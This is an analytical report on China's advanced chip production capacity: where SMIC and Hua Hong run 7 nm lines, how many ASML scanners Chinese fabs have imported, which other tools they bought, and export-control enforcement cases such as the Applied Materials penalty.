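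SMIC counts SMSC as a subsidiary in its accounts despite owning less than half of it, so the group's reported equity includes stakes held by outside investors. At the end of 2025, those stakes made up $13.6 billion of the $35 billion total. This arrangement lets SMIC build expensive fabs without raising all the money itself, and state investors may accept lower returns than private ones would.

SMIC has sold 7 nm chips since 2022, and two separate descriptions of the company place that process at SMSC. The location of N+3 is less certain. SMSC is the most likely place because N+3 falls within the range of "14 nm and below", but taking a chip apart identifies only the process, not where SMIC made it.

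The scale of the expansion is also unclear. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The new capital fits that plan, but Zhao told investors that SMIC had bought some key machines before it could get the supporting ones, so the key machines might not go into use in 2026. He expected the company to add capacity for about 40,000 12-inch wafers a month that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*, but did not specify how much of it would be advanced.

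### Huali and the second 7 nm producer

Until 2026 SMIC was the only Chinese company known to make 7 nm chips. In March, four people told Reuters that the Hua Hong group was preparing a 7 nm process at Huali Microelectronics, its contract chipmaking business, according to Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026). The site is Fab 6 in Shanghai, the most advanced of the group's seven plants. Huali's website describes Fab 6 as a 28 nm and 22 nm plant.

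Three of Reuters' sources said that Huawei had worked with Huali on the 7 nm technology. Two said that Huali planned an initial capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, and more later. One said that Biren, a Chinese AI chip designer that lost access to TSMC after the United States blacklisted it in 2023, was using the line for a tape-out, in which a designer sends a finished design to be made as a prototype. A separate source said that development had begun in 2025 with help from Chinese toolmakers, including the Huawei-backed SiCarrier. Reuters could not establish how Huali had reached 7 nm, how many of its chips worked or which companies supplied the main machines. Hua Hong, Huali and Huawei did not respond to its questions.

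Huali could probably meet its first target of a few thousand wafers a month with a handful of scanners, even with downtime and repeated work, since one NXT:1980i has a theoretical ceiling of almost 6,000. A 28 nm fab normally has immersion scanners already, so Fab 6 would be an example of the line upgrades that the CTS study described. Huali would find it harder to get enough working chips from the new process than to find the machines for it.

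In April 2026 the US Commerce Department told several toolmakers by letter to stop some shipments to two Hua Hong facilities that officials thought might make China's most sophisticated chips, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*. One was Fab 6. The other, called "8a", does not appear on the company's website, and sources believed it was under construction. The department can use such "is-informed" letters to impose a licence requirement on named companies without writing a new rule. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA were believed to be among the recipients.

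The letters add some weight to the claim about Fab 6, because officials may have information that reporters do not. But Reuters learned of the letters from two unnamed people and the department declined to comment, so they do not independently confirm the claim. There is no public evidence of installed tools at 8a, or even of what the plant would make. Hua Hong might also replace the blocked American machines with ones from China or other countries. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, said the order would work only if it also covered shipments from American toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries.

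Other unnamed sources told Reuters that Huawei planned to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong. That would give Huawei a second supplier, but a line of a few thousand wafers could fill only a small part of its orders at first.

### Who owns Huali, and what Hua Hong reports

Hua Hong Semiconductor, the group's listed company, has meanwhile been buying Huali. Its May 2026 filing names four sellers: the state-owned parent group, a Shanghai chip investment fund, the second phase of the Big Fund and another Shanghai-backed fund. The securities regulator registered the deal in July. In September the company finished issuing the shares to pay for a 97.4988 percent stake, as Chen (2026) reported in *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*.

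The purchase does not seem to include the 7 nm line. TrendForce (2025) described it as a way to combine the group's 65/55 nm and 40 nm capacity, and its later summary refers to the purchase of Huali's Fab 5. Reuters reports that Fab 5 makes chips at 40 to 55 nm. If Fab 6 stays with the unlisted part of the group, Hua Hong Semiconductor's results will not show the cost or output of 7 nm production. Most press reports call both plants Huali, so the sale is easy to mistake for the transfer of an advanced fab.

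Hua Hong's listed company's own expansion is in older technology. Its capacity rose from 489,000 8-inch equivalent wafers a month in the first quarter of 2026 to 508,000 in the second, when it ran at 102.8 percent utilisation. On 1 September it announced a third plant in Wuxi, a city west of Shanghai, which would make about 55,000 12-inch wafers a month, as 陈 (2026) reported in *华虹宏力及子公司拟合计逾21亿美元增资无锡三期 建12英寸特色工艺晶圆产线*. The plant will use "specialty" processes, which at Hua Hong cover products such as power devices, analogue chips and embedded memory.

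Hua Hong and a wholly owned subsidiary will together hold 51 percent of the Wuxi company, which will have $4.17 billion in registered capital. A Wuxi investment company will hold 20 percent, a Beijing-based fund 15 percent and a China Development Bank vehicle 14 percent. The company was founded in October 2025 and had no business when Hua Hong made the announcement, so the fab was still a funded plan. By then Hua Hong had moved in all the machines for the previous Wuxi phase, which it expected to reach its planned 83,000 wafers a month by the end of September.

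The Wuxi expansion will add many times more wafers than Huali's first 7 nm target, but none are meant for advanced logic. Headlines about Chinese chip expansion often combine the two kinds of capacity. In early December, *Hua Hong Semiconductor Aktie*, an article on a German investor website, reported that state funds had raised the parent group's registered capital to 19.7 billion yuan and that the listed company had assigned more money to the third Wuxi plant. The increase at the parent could help pay for Fab 6, but the article presented it as support for older types of chips.

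### SMIC's plants in Beijing

SMIC's annual report lists three subsidiaries in Beijing: SMIC Beijing, SMNC and SMBC. SMNC, or Semiconductor Manufacturing North China, has the most detailed public record of the three. SMIC founded it in 2013, and it runs a 12-inch fab in Yizhuang, an industrial district in the south-east of the city. Its processes cover logic, radio and high-voltage chips and embedded memory, according to TrendForce.

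SMIC owned 51 percent of SMNC and agreed in December 2025 to buy the remaining 49 percent with new shares. The deal was worth $5.79 billion, according to Electronics360's *Chinese foundry SMIC to take full control of SMNC* (2025), which puts the value of the whole company at about $11.8 billion. China's securities regulator approved the share issue on 21 May 2026. SMIC's notice of the approval lists the shares that each seller would receive:

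| Seller | New SMIC shares |
|---|---|
| Big Fund, first phase | 357.3 million |
| Beijing fund for chip manufacturing and equipment | 100.5 million |
| Beijing E-Town, the development zone's investment company | 64.2 million |
| Zhongguancun Development Group | 12.6 million |
| Beijing Industrial Development Investment Management | 12.6 million |

SMIC announced on 12 June that it had taken ownership of the stake and on 24 June that it had issued the shares. SMIC now wholly owns SMNC. In effect, the state exchanged its share of this Beijing fab for a larger share of SMIC as a whole, with the first phase of the Big Fund raising its holding in SMIC from 4.79 to 9.25 percent.

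Electronics360 expected SMIC's purchase of the rest of SMNC to expand its capabilities at older nodes. The purchase did not increase SMIC's wafer output, because SMIC already controlled SMNC and counted it as a subsidiary. Its connection to advanced chips is financial. Analysts cited by TrendForce argued that full control would let SMIC use cash from SMNC's established lines to cover the cost of starting up new fabs, which carry heavy depreciation before they earn much. As examples of fabs still adding capacity, they gave "SMIC Beijing" and SMIC Oriental (SMOC in the annual report). By "SMIC Beijing" they probably meant SMBC, which is newer than the subsidiary that SMIC calls SMIC Beijing.

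SMIC reportedly also makes 7 nm chips in Beijing. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, a 2025 feature based largely on unnamed industry executives, reported that engineers in the south-east of the city were working around the clock to raise output of 14 nm and even 7 nm chips. SemiAnalysis also lists Beijing among the places where SMIC has expanded its advanced lines. Nikkei Asia did not name the subsidiary, and the location could refer to SMNC or its neighbours in Yizhuang.

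Reports of 7 nm production in Beijing do not quite match the accounts that place it at SMSC in Shanghai. SMIC could run the same process in both cities, since foundries often copy a working process from one plant to another, or it could do part of the work in each. The evidence shows that SMIC has fabs and working machines in Beijing. Unnamed sources say some of those machines make 7 nm chips, but it is unknown how many of the machines do so.

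The difference matters for export controls because US officials treat SMIC companies differently. SMIC disclosed that the United States gave some of its affiliates a stricter "Footnote 5" designation on the Entity List in 2024. A plant without that designation might still get tools that a known advanced fab could not, even if the plant also made 7 nm wafers, unless the MATCH Act removed the distinction.

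### Shenzhen and the plants linked to Huawei

SemiAnalysis lists Shenzhen, Huawei's home city, alongside Shanghai and Beijing. SMIC has a major subsidiary there, but its annual report does not mention what the plants make. The evidence for advanced production at SMIC Shenzhen is therefore weaker than for Beijing, where Nikkei Asia's reporting supports the analysts' view.

Other reports describe plants that would produce mainly for Huawei but not belong to SMIC or Hua Hong. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Huawei wanted to begin production at a plant dedicated to AI chips by the end of that year, and that two more would open in 2026. Together the three could make more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time. The newspaper's sources did not make clear who owned the plants, and Huawei said it had no plans for its own fabs.

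The plants could exist despite Huawei's denial. A company could build a fab with Huawei's engineers, equipment and orders while someone other than Huawei held the shares. This could also make it easier to buy tools, as with the substitute companies the House Select Committee described.

Reporting from 2026 names two companies of this kind, though they may not be the ones the Financial Times meant. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), a summary of Nikkei's reporting, describes PengXinWei as a research base for Huawei's chip development and pilot lines. A pilot line makes wafers, usually in small numbers, to develop a process. For Dongguan Guangmao Technologies, the sources described only an aim to make chips more advanced than 10 nm.

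The first of the three AI chip plants may have opened late or started with a node older than 7 nm. In March 2026, three months after the reported deadline, Reuters still described SMIC as the only Chinese company able to make 7 nm chips. Another possibility is that SMIC runs the plant, in which case the estimates for SMIC could already include its output.

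## How many lithography machines China has imported

China's scanner imports are better documented than the locations of its 7 nm lines, which outsiders know about mostly from unnamed sources. ASML makes most of the immersion scanners that Chinese fabs use and reports its sales every quarter, so analysts can compare estimates of the number in China with the company's accounts.

The most detailed estimate, as reported by Lianhe Zaobao, is that Chinese-owned fabs imported 343 ASML immersion scanners between 2012 and the first quarter of 2026. It comes from *DUV Immersion Lithography*, a September 2026 CTS study by Nicholas Brown, a former US export control official, and Saif Khan, who advised the White House and the Commerce Department on technology policy.

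### What the 343 machines are

| Models | Scanners imported | Can Chinese-owned fabs still buy them? |
|---|---|---|
| Older than the NXT:1980i | About 45 | Possibly, if ASML still has the parts to build them |
| NXT:1980i | About 270 | Yes, with a Dutch licence |
| Newer than the NXT:1980i | 28 | No |

ASML has never sold a machine called the NXT:1980i. According to Tom's Hardware, the label probably covers both the original 1980Di and the newer 1980Fi, which processes more wafers. Two fabs that each have ten "NXT:1980i" scanners may therefore have different capacities.

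Accounts of the study differ on which models the 28 newest machines are. Tom's Hardware lists 22 NXT:2050i and six NXT:2000i, while Lianhe Zaobao describes them as NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. The total is the same either way, but the models could matter for the most demanding chips, because the NXT:2100i aligns layers about twice as accurately as the NXT:1980i. A fab would probably use its best-aligned scanners for the layers with the least room for error.

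Chinese fabs began importing the NXT:1980i in the late 2010s and bought it much faster after the Dutch government announced its 2023 restrictions on better models. Brown and Khan estimate that they imported about 90 in 2024 and 89 in 2025. These make up two-thirds of the NXT:1980i scanners in the count and more than half of all 343 machines counted. Much of the fleet is therefore new, and some of it may not yet be part of a finished production line.

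Brown and Khan counted machines imported since 2012 without subtracting those that fabs have retired or re-exported, so the number in China today could be lower. They also left out foreign-owned plants, such as TSMC's fab in Nanjing, because Chinese chipmakers do not control the scanners there.

The count also covers only ASML's machines. Nikon makes immersion scanners too, and Brown and Khan want governments to ban sales of those as well. In *Lithography War* (2026), @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography, says that Nikon's immersion scanners are as good as ASML's but that Nikon cannot get them into advanced fabs. If so, leaving them out makes little difference to an estimate of 7 nm capacity.

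### Checking the count against ASML's accounts

In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an October 2026 interview, Brown said the fleet size and import rate were both estimates. ASML publishes the number of immersion scanners it sells worldwide and China's share of its revenue from all types of machine. Neither figure gives the number of immersion scanners sold to China, and Tom's Hardware points out that nobody can reconstruct the study's annual figures from ASML's accounts. Readers can still use the accounts to check whether those figures are plausible.

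| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners ASML sold worldwide | 129 | 131 |
| NXT:1980i scanners imported by Chinese-owned fabs, CTS estimate | About 90 | 89 |
| Implied Chinese share of immersion scanners | 70 percent | 68 percent |
| ASML's sales of machines | €21.8 billion | €24.5 billion |
| China's share of those sales | 41 percent | 33 percent |
| Implied sales of machines to China | €8.9 billion | €8.1 billion |

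If the estimate is right, ASML sold about 40 immersion scanners a year to the rest of the world. That seems low, since fabs with EUV machines still use immersion scanners for many layers. But ASML said that in 2025 its DUV business in China was stronger than it had expected, while demand for mainstream chipmaking equipment elsewhere remained weak.

The strongest support comes from an October 2025 study by the House Select Committee on the CCP, which drew on the toolmakers' own sales data. It found that ASML had sold a majority of its immersion systems to China. SpaceWar gives the share as 70 percent in 2024, up from 26 percent in 2022. Seventy percent of 129 is 90, which matches the CTS estimate for 2024. The two may not be independent, because Brown and Khan could have used the committee's percentage.

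ASML's revenue provides another test. Subtracting income from servicing and upgrades from the China revenue in the full-year results from ASML (2026) leaves about €17 billion spent on machines over the two years, or roughly $19 billion at $1.12 to the euro. Brown and Khan estimate that Chinese-owned fabs spent more than $13 billion in that period on NXT:1980i scanners, at about $73 million per scanner. That would leave around $6 billion for the other kinds of machine ASML sells in China and for purchases by foreign-owned fabs.

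This test is fairly loose. At $73 million each, $19 billion would buy about 260 scanners, so the accounts are compatible with any total up to that number but rule out much higher ones. A much lower total would be hard to reconcile with the accounts unless Chinese fabs had spent very heavily on less advanced machines.

Other published totals add little. @lithos_graphein refers to an estimated 350 advanced scanners in operation, worth more than $25 billion, which may be the CTS total rounded up. In April 2026, before the CTS study came out, Fedasiuk and Torres put China's fleet at "several hundred" DUV machines, a broader category that also includes dry scanners, which print without water.

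### Why China's share fell, and what happened in 2026

China's share of ASML's machine sales fell between 2024 and 2025 mostly because EUV machines, which China cannot buy, made up more of the total. They rose from 38 to 48 percent of ASML's system revenue, according to Tom's Hardware. The fall is therefore weak evidence that Chinese fabs lost interest or that the controls were working. Excluding EUV, China's share was about 66 percent in 2024 and 63 percent in 2025. Chinese buyers spent about a tenth less in euros, but the CTS estimate of NXT:1980i imports hardly changed.

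China's share fell more sharply in early 2026, to 19 percent in the first quarter and 14 percent in the second. ASML's second-quarter revenue was about €9.3 billion, including servicing. Even if all of that had come from machines, 14 percent of it would have bought only about 20 NXT:1980i scanners. Chinese fabs had been buying 22 a quarter in 2025, so their purchases must have slowed.

ASML's sales to China then picked up again. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter* (2026) puts China at 23 percent of system sales in the third quarter, or about €1.9 billion, close to China's quarterly average for 2025. But China accounted for only about 45 percent of non-EUV sales, because customers elsewhere were buying more. ASML sold 45 immersion scanners worldwide in those three months, compared with 131 in all of 2025.

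The CTS count stops in March 2026, so it misses these purchases. If Chinese fabs spent the same share of their money on the NXT:1980i as in 2024 and 2025, they would have bought perhaps ten in the second quarter and about 20 in the third, bringing the running total to around 370 by the end of September. This estimate is rough, because a few large orders of other machines could change it considerably.

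ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026) reports that the finance chief, Roger Dassen, was referring to revenue from systems, which excludes servicing and upgrades. If servicing and upgrades keep bringing in about €3.3 billion a quarter, as they did in the third quarter, China would buy €6 billion to €7 billion of machines, about a fifth less than in 2025. Tom's Hardware applies the 20 percent to ASML's total revenue and gets €8.8 billion to €9 billion, which would be more than China spent on machines in 2025.

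Chinese fabs may also face more competition for machines. ASML expects demand to exceed its output in 2027 and 2028, even though it plans to raise its capacity to build immersion scanners by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028. Some customers already want to order for 2030. A Chinese fab that delays its order may have to wait for a delivery slot as well as a Dutch licence.

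### Old orders or stockpiling

ASML and its critics explain the 2024 peak differently. ASML attributed it partly to older Chinese orders that supply shortages had delayed. On this account, sales would return to normal once the company had filled those orders. In October 2024, ASML (2024) told investors that China was moving towards "more historically normal percentages" of its business.

Brown and Khan describe China's purchases as stockpiling. After the Dutch government restricted the better immersion models, Chinese buyers had good reason to expect that the NXT:1980i would be restricted next, and it was. At the start of 2024, the Financial Times article *ASML's poor quarter is not a good reason to fret* reported that China had taken 49 percent of the machines ASML sold in one quarter, as local chipmakers bought up older equipment that the rules still allowed.

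Both explanations probably hold for 2024. The backlog explains 2025 less well, because ASML had expected its Chinese business to shrink, and that business did better than planned. SMIC also bought key machines before the supporting ones, which would make sense if it feared losing access.

Chinese chipmakers were also building many ordinary fabs, which need scanners too. Dassen said in October 2026 that demand in China came from mainstream logic chips and memory and from new plants coming online, and that it looked very strong for 2027 and beyond. ASML has a commercial interest in describing its customers this way, while Brown and Khan are campaigning for a ban. We can't tell from the number of machines sold which description is more accurate, because the accounts record a scanner for a 28 nm fab the same way as one for a 7 nm fab.

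### What a shipment cannot show

ASML reports sales by country, not by fab, but the House committee's data include some information about individual buyers. From 2022 to 2024, five Chinese companies under US restrictions, including SMIC and the memory maker YMTC, were among the 30 largest customers of each of the five toolmakers the committee studied, SpaceWar reports. Most of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024 came from state-owned companies. Early data for 2025 showed that sales by toolmakers outside the United States to restricted companies fell only slightly.

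These findings show that restricted companies were still buying equipment, but they cover every kind of machine, so they are not a count of SMIC's scanners. CNAS (2025) notes that restricted companies can also get machines illegally from companies the controls do not cover, so the buyer may not be the user.

It is also unclear how many of the scanners are working. The count would include a machine that arrived in late 2025 whether it is in a crate, in a half-finished fab or in full production. Tom's Hardware says it does not know how many of the more capable scanners are operational. ASML probably has a good idea, because it services the machines and, according to @lithos_graphein, they generate data that even the fabs running them cannot see, but it does not publish this information.

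The last unknown is which chips the machines print. The CTS count includes scanners at memory makers as well as logic fabs. Brown and Khan say that the NXT:1980i can make both 7 nm logic and two generations of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory used beside the processor in AI accelerators. Brown told ChinaTalk that it might also be able to make some of the next generation, HBM3. Huawei's accelerators therefore need scanner time for both logic and memory. Chinese memory makers also use immersion scanners for ordinary memory, and logic fabs use them for 28 nm chips.

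If, hypothetically, half of the 270 NXT:1980i scanners printed memory and half of the rest printed 28 nm chips, only about 67 would be left for 7 nm logic. Using all 270 for 7 nm logic would quadruple that number. Brown and Khan estimate that one NXT:1980i in a well-equipped fab could support more than 100,000 chips a year equivalent to Huawei's Ascend 910C, so a difference of even 20 scanners could change output by millions of chips a year.

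The total is most useful as an upper limit. Brown used it this way when he told ChinaTalk that the existing fleet could not match American AI chip production through 2035, even if China used every machine for AI chips. The total is much less useful for estimating what SMIC and Huali make now, because nobody outside the companies knows how many scanners they have assigned to advanced lines.

### Upgrading the machines already in China

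Chinese fabs are also upgrading subsystems of their older ASML immersion scanners to improve accuracy, stability and throughput, according to a Tom's Hardware summary of a Financial Times report. Tom's Hardware says the upgrades would never bring the machines up to the level of EUV, but could recover a meaningful amount of capacity at the advanced nodes that DUV can reach.

The NXT:1980i's resolution is already close to its physical limit, so upgrades can improve overlay and speed more than resolution. Overlay depends partly on the stage that carries the wafer and the sensors that track its position, so better versions of these parts can reduce alignment errors.

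If a fab could reduce the overlay error of an NXT:1980i from its usual 2.5 nm to the 1.3 nm of an NXT:2100i, the error on a 5 nm chip with 14 nm gaps between its wires would fall from 18 percent of the gap to 9 percent. That would make multipatterning considerably easier, but there is no public evidence that a Chinese fab has achieved an improvement of this size.

Higher speed has a more direct effect on capacity. If upgrades made all 343 scanners 10 percent faster, the gain would equal about 34 additional machines, more than a third of a year's imports at the 2025 rate. If better parts also made all of the 45 or so oldest scanners accurate enough for work that fabs now give to the NXT:1980i, the number of machines in that class would increase by about a sixth.

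ASML also sells upgrades that let installed scanners process more wafers, which chipmakers can use to add capacity much faster than by ordering new machines or building fabs. Strong demand for these upgrades helped push ASML's servicing and upgrade revenue about €400 million above its forecast in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That figure covers customers worldwide, so it doesn't show how much Chinese fabs bought.

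Neither kind of upgrade would change the CTS total, which counts whole machines. Fedasiuk and Torres therefore want governments to restrict China's ability to upgrade older scanners as well as buy them.

CNAS expects the fleet to decline quickly if ASML stops servicing it. But @lithos_graphein thinks a withdrawal would help China in the long run, because a local toolmaker, Shanghai Aishengna, would be free to service the machines, take them apart and collect the data that ASML uses to improve its designs. Both could be right if output fell at first and Chinese engineers learned from the machines over several years. The reported upgrades suggest that Chinese fabs can already work on some parts of a scanner. Keeping hundreds of scanners aligned to within a few nanometres without ASML's parts or data would be much harder.

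## Imported deposition, etch and inspection tools

A wafer passes through many other machines between exposures, and Chinese 7 nm lines depend on imports for these too. The main sellers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The House Select Committee on the CCP estimates that these four companies and ASML hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment.

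### What happens between exposures

Printing fine lines without EUV depends heavily on atomic layer deposition (ALD), which lays down the films that become spacers. The machine feeds gases into a chamber in alternating pulses. Each gas reacts only until it has covered the surface, so the number of pulses determines the film's thickness. The thickness of a spacer becomes the width of a finished line, so a film 1 nm too thick makes every line about 1 nm too wide.

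The fab then removes the mandrels with a selective etch, which limits damage to the spacers by attacking the mandrel material much faster. If the etch removes the mandrel 20 times as fast as the spacer, clearing 40 nm of mandrel still takes up to 2 nm off the spacer.

Epitaxy grows new crystal on the silicon, continuing its atomic pattern. At both ends of some transistors, the fab cuts away part of the fin and regrows it in silicon-germanium, whose atoms sit slightly further apart. This squeezes the silicon in between and lets current flow more easily. Ion implanters fire charged atoms of elements such as boron into the silicon to control where and how well it conducts. Polishing machines flatten the wafer dozens of times because a scanner can't keep an uneven surface in focus.

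Inspection machines detect flaws such as stray particles and broken lines, and metrology machines measure line widths, film thickness and overlay. Neither changes the wafer, so a fab could run for a while without enough of them. But its engineers would struggle to find which of a thousand steps was ruining the chips, and yield would stay low.

Applied Materials sells machines for most of these steps. Lam concentrates on etching, deposition and cleaning. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company, makes machines for the same three steps and for coating wafers with resist and developing it, so a fab that can't buy an American etcher can try to buy a Japanese one. KLA specialises in inspection and measurement, where one of its two main rivals, Applied Materials, is also American.

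### What the toolmakers sold to China

For its October 2025 study, the Select Committee obtained sales figures from all five companies for the 2022 to 2024 financial years and part of 2025. Chinese customers spent $38 billion on products and services in 2024, or 39 percent of the companies' worldwide revenue. That was 66 percent more than in 2022, which puts the 2022 total at about $23 billion. Some of the toolmakers told the committee that they had shipped Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022 to make up for spending cuts by customers elsewhere in 2023.

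State-owned companies accounted for 69 percent of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, or about $26 billion. The committee counted a company as state-owned if the Chinese government ultimately held at least 50.1 percent of it. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of worldwide revenue that came from these companies more than doubled at each toolmaker. A state-owned fab may be able to buy machines long before it needs them, so some of the growth could be due to stockpiling.

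The committee also counted sales to "restricted" companies, meaning those on any of three lists that the US Commerce, Treasury and Defense departments keep. Such sales can be legal. In 2024 the three American toolmakers together sold $786 million of equipment to companies that were already restricted, while Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. Since 2022 the American sales had fallen by 56 percent, while those of Tokyo Electron and ASML had more than tripled. (A footnote in the study has the American sales growing by 16 percent instead, but this looks like an error, because the other figures fit the fall.)

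Together these sales came to about $5 billion, or 13 percent of what Chinese customers spent. Buyers that were not on any of the three lists at the time spent the rest.

The figures are strong evidence of who bought equipment, because sellers know whom they billed, but much weaker evidence of what the equipment does now. They don't separate tools for 7 nm logic from tools for memory or older chips, and they can't show whether a buyer installed a machine, stored it or passed it on. The companies' financial years also end at different times, so "2024" combines several 12-month periods. The committee took the companies' figures as accurate and published only totals and percentages, which outsiders can't check against the original records.

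### Buyers that were not yet on a list

SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, all of which the committee links to Huawei, were each among the 30 largest Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. Washington did not add them to the Entity List until December 2024, and before then American companies could sell them many tools without a licence.

Lam's sales show the largest shift. Companies that were already restricted provided 29 percent of its Chinese revenue in 2023 and 7 percent in 2024. But the share from all companies restricted by February 2025 rose from 39 to 59 percent, and sales to them rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. Sales to companies that Washington restricted only later therefore grew from about a tenth of Lam's Chinese revenue in 2023 to about half in 2024.

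The committee concluded that Lam "may have" moved sales from restricted companies to newer ones that were taking over their role, but it did not accuse Lam of breaking the law. Sales to the memory maker CXMT could also explain part of the increase. CXMT counts as restricted in the February 2025 figures because the Defense Department put it on its list of Chinese military companies that January. It was expanding its own memory production, so any Lam sales to it would raise the total even though it was not taking over another company's role.

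In 2024, Lam and KLA together earned 20 percent of their worldwide revenue from companies that were restricted by February 2025, but only 2 percent from companies that were already restricted when they bought. For ASML and Tokyo Electron combined, 19 percent came from companies restricted by February 2025 and 9 percent from companies already restricted when they bought. The American companies mostly stopped selling to customers once they were listed, so each new listing had an effect, but often after the customer had bought a great deal.

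Lam's China sales were already falling by the time of the December listings. In the last three months of 2024 they dropped 10 percent from a year earlier to $1.4 billion, and from 40 to 31 percent of its revenue, according to Fortune (2025). In 2024 the heads of ASML and of ASM, a separate Dutch company that makes ALD machines, said that Chinese customers were still "digesting" earlier purchases, which CSIS took to mean that many tools were waiting to be installed.

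### How SMIC eased a shortage at its 7 nm line

SMIC has been on the Entity List since December 2020, but it could still get American equipment under licence. The Select Committee reviewed data on two toolmakers' licence applications to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one company applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 110 and refused 22, and the rest were pending or had been returned without a decision. The other applied for 66 and received 39. The committee thought it very unlikely that these licences covered advanced equipment, so they would have helped SMIC's older lines more than its 7 nm line.

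CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025, describes how SMIC equipped its 7 nm line. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC had stockpiled enough immersion scanners for 85,000 wafers a month at two Shanghai plants, SN1 and SN2. SN2, which made its 7 nm chips, was producing only about 20,000 wafers a month. SMIC was short of American etching, deposition, inspection and metrology tools. The lack of inspection and metrology tools was also lowering its yield.

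If SMIC had divided the scanners evenly between the plants, as it once planned to divide their capacity, SN2 would have had enough for about 42,500 wafers a month, and more than half of that scanner capacity would have gone unused. Counts of imported scanners can therefore greatly overstate how many advanced wafers a fab can make.

SMIC solved the problem by buying machines that were already in China, according to the same sources. SiEn, Pengxinxu (which CSIS calls Pensun) and a Huawei fab in Dongguan had bought American tools legally. SiEn and Pengxinxu had assured the sellers that they would use the tools only for chips less advanced than 14 nm, and had denied any connection with Huawei. They had too few customers to keep all the machines running, and some had never run. One source described the strategy as buying as much as possible while it was still possible.

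SMIC negotiated the purchase in the last quarter of 2024 and completed it in the first quarter of 2025. The sources believed all the machines were either running at SN2 or awaiting installation there. CSIS said SMIC's 7 nm production with American equipment was already illegal under US rules, so needing another licence to move the tools was unlikely to deter the company.

The December 2024 listings stopped American companies from selling SiEn and Pengxinxu more machines without a licence, but by then the machines SMIC wanted were already in China. An earlier listing might have prevented the whole transfer.

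CSIS relied on unnamed sources, and the Select Committee's data support only part of its account. The data confirm that SiEn and Pengxinxu were large customers of every toolmaker, but they don't show where the machines went next. Nobody has published a list of the tools or satellite images of the move. CSIS's sources expected SMIC to reach 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of 2025, but estimates of its actual output differ widely, so the extra output is also hard to confirm.

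### The Applied Materials case

The case against Applied Materials rests on official documents and an admission by the company. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, from early 2026, covers 56 violations between November 2020 and July 2022, all involving ion implanters for SMIC or its subsidiaries, worth $126,250,150 in total.

Applied Materials built the main modules of these machines in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them directly to SMIC until September 2020. Earlier that year, its staff had begun planning for possible US restrictions on SMIC. Under what they called the "dual-build" process, the Gloucester plant would partly assemble the modules and send them with the remaining parts to a subsidiary in South Korea, which would finish and test them and ship them to China.

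On 25 September 2020 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Applied Materials by letter that it needed a licence to send SMIC certain equipment, including ion implanters. The next day a manager wrote that "we need to go into hyper drive" on the plan to ship through Korea. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List on 18 December, and the first machine went through Korea in March 2021. By June 2022 Applied Materials had sent equipment for 54 implanters. BIS also counted two attempted shipments.

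Applied Materials' trade compliance staff believed the work in Korea had "substantially transformed" the modules into foreign goods, which American rules would not cover. That test comes from customs law and is not in the export regulations. BIS found that the equipment was still American, because production had begun in Massachusetts and almost all the parts came from there. It accepted that the company had misunderstood the rules, but also described strong commercial pressure. Applied Materials stood to lose $112 million to $150 million a year in implanter sales, and more than $1 billion a year if SMIC took all its business elsewhere.

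Applied Materials agreed to pay $252,500,300, twice the value of the equipment and the most that the law allows. It must also audit its export compliance twice. BIS imposed a three-year ban on its exports but suspended it for as long as the company meets the terms. BIS said that the employees and executives responsible no longer work there. The company said that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their inquiries without taking action, TrendForce reported.

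Implanters went to six SMIC subsidiaries, including SMSC in Shanghai, which runs the 7 nm process, and SMNC in Beijing. SMIC's managers urged Applied Materials to ship quickly because implanters were "the bottle neck for SMNC expansion". This is official evidence that a shortage of one type of supporting machine was limiting SMIC's growth in Beijing, but it does not show that SMNC made 7 nm chips, since fabs use the same kind of implanter for older chips. BIS did not say how many machines went to each plant.

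The shipments ended before Washington introduced its countrywide controls in October 2022, so the case is little evidence of how SMIC has bought equipment since then. It does show that a determined supplier could keep delivering for more than a year after Washington put SMIC on the Entity List, and the penalty came more than three years after the last shipment.

### Lines without a full set of machines

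SMIC described a similar problem on an earnings call in February 2026. Zhao Haijun, its co-chief executive, said that SMIC had bought key equipment in advance but might not yet have bought the supporting equipment. The machines might therefore not form complete production lines that year, according to the transcript by 業績會第一現場, *SMIC Q4 2025 Earnings Live Broadcast*. Zhao blamed external factors. A summary of the call by Dolphin Research also mentions uneven deliveries that had delayed full output from new lines.

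SMIC's capital spending in 2025 was higher than planned at the start of the year. Zhao said the company had brought forward purchases partly because suppliers were taking longer to deliver. SMIC added capacity for about 50,000 12-inch wafers a month in 2025 and expected to add only about 40,000 in 2026 with much the same spending. The mismatch between machines could explain part of that slowdown, though the price and type of the machines would matter too.

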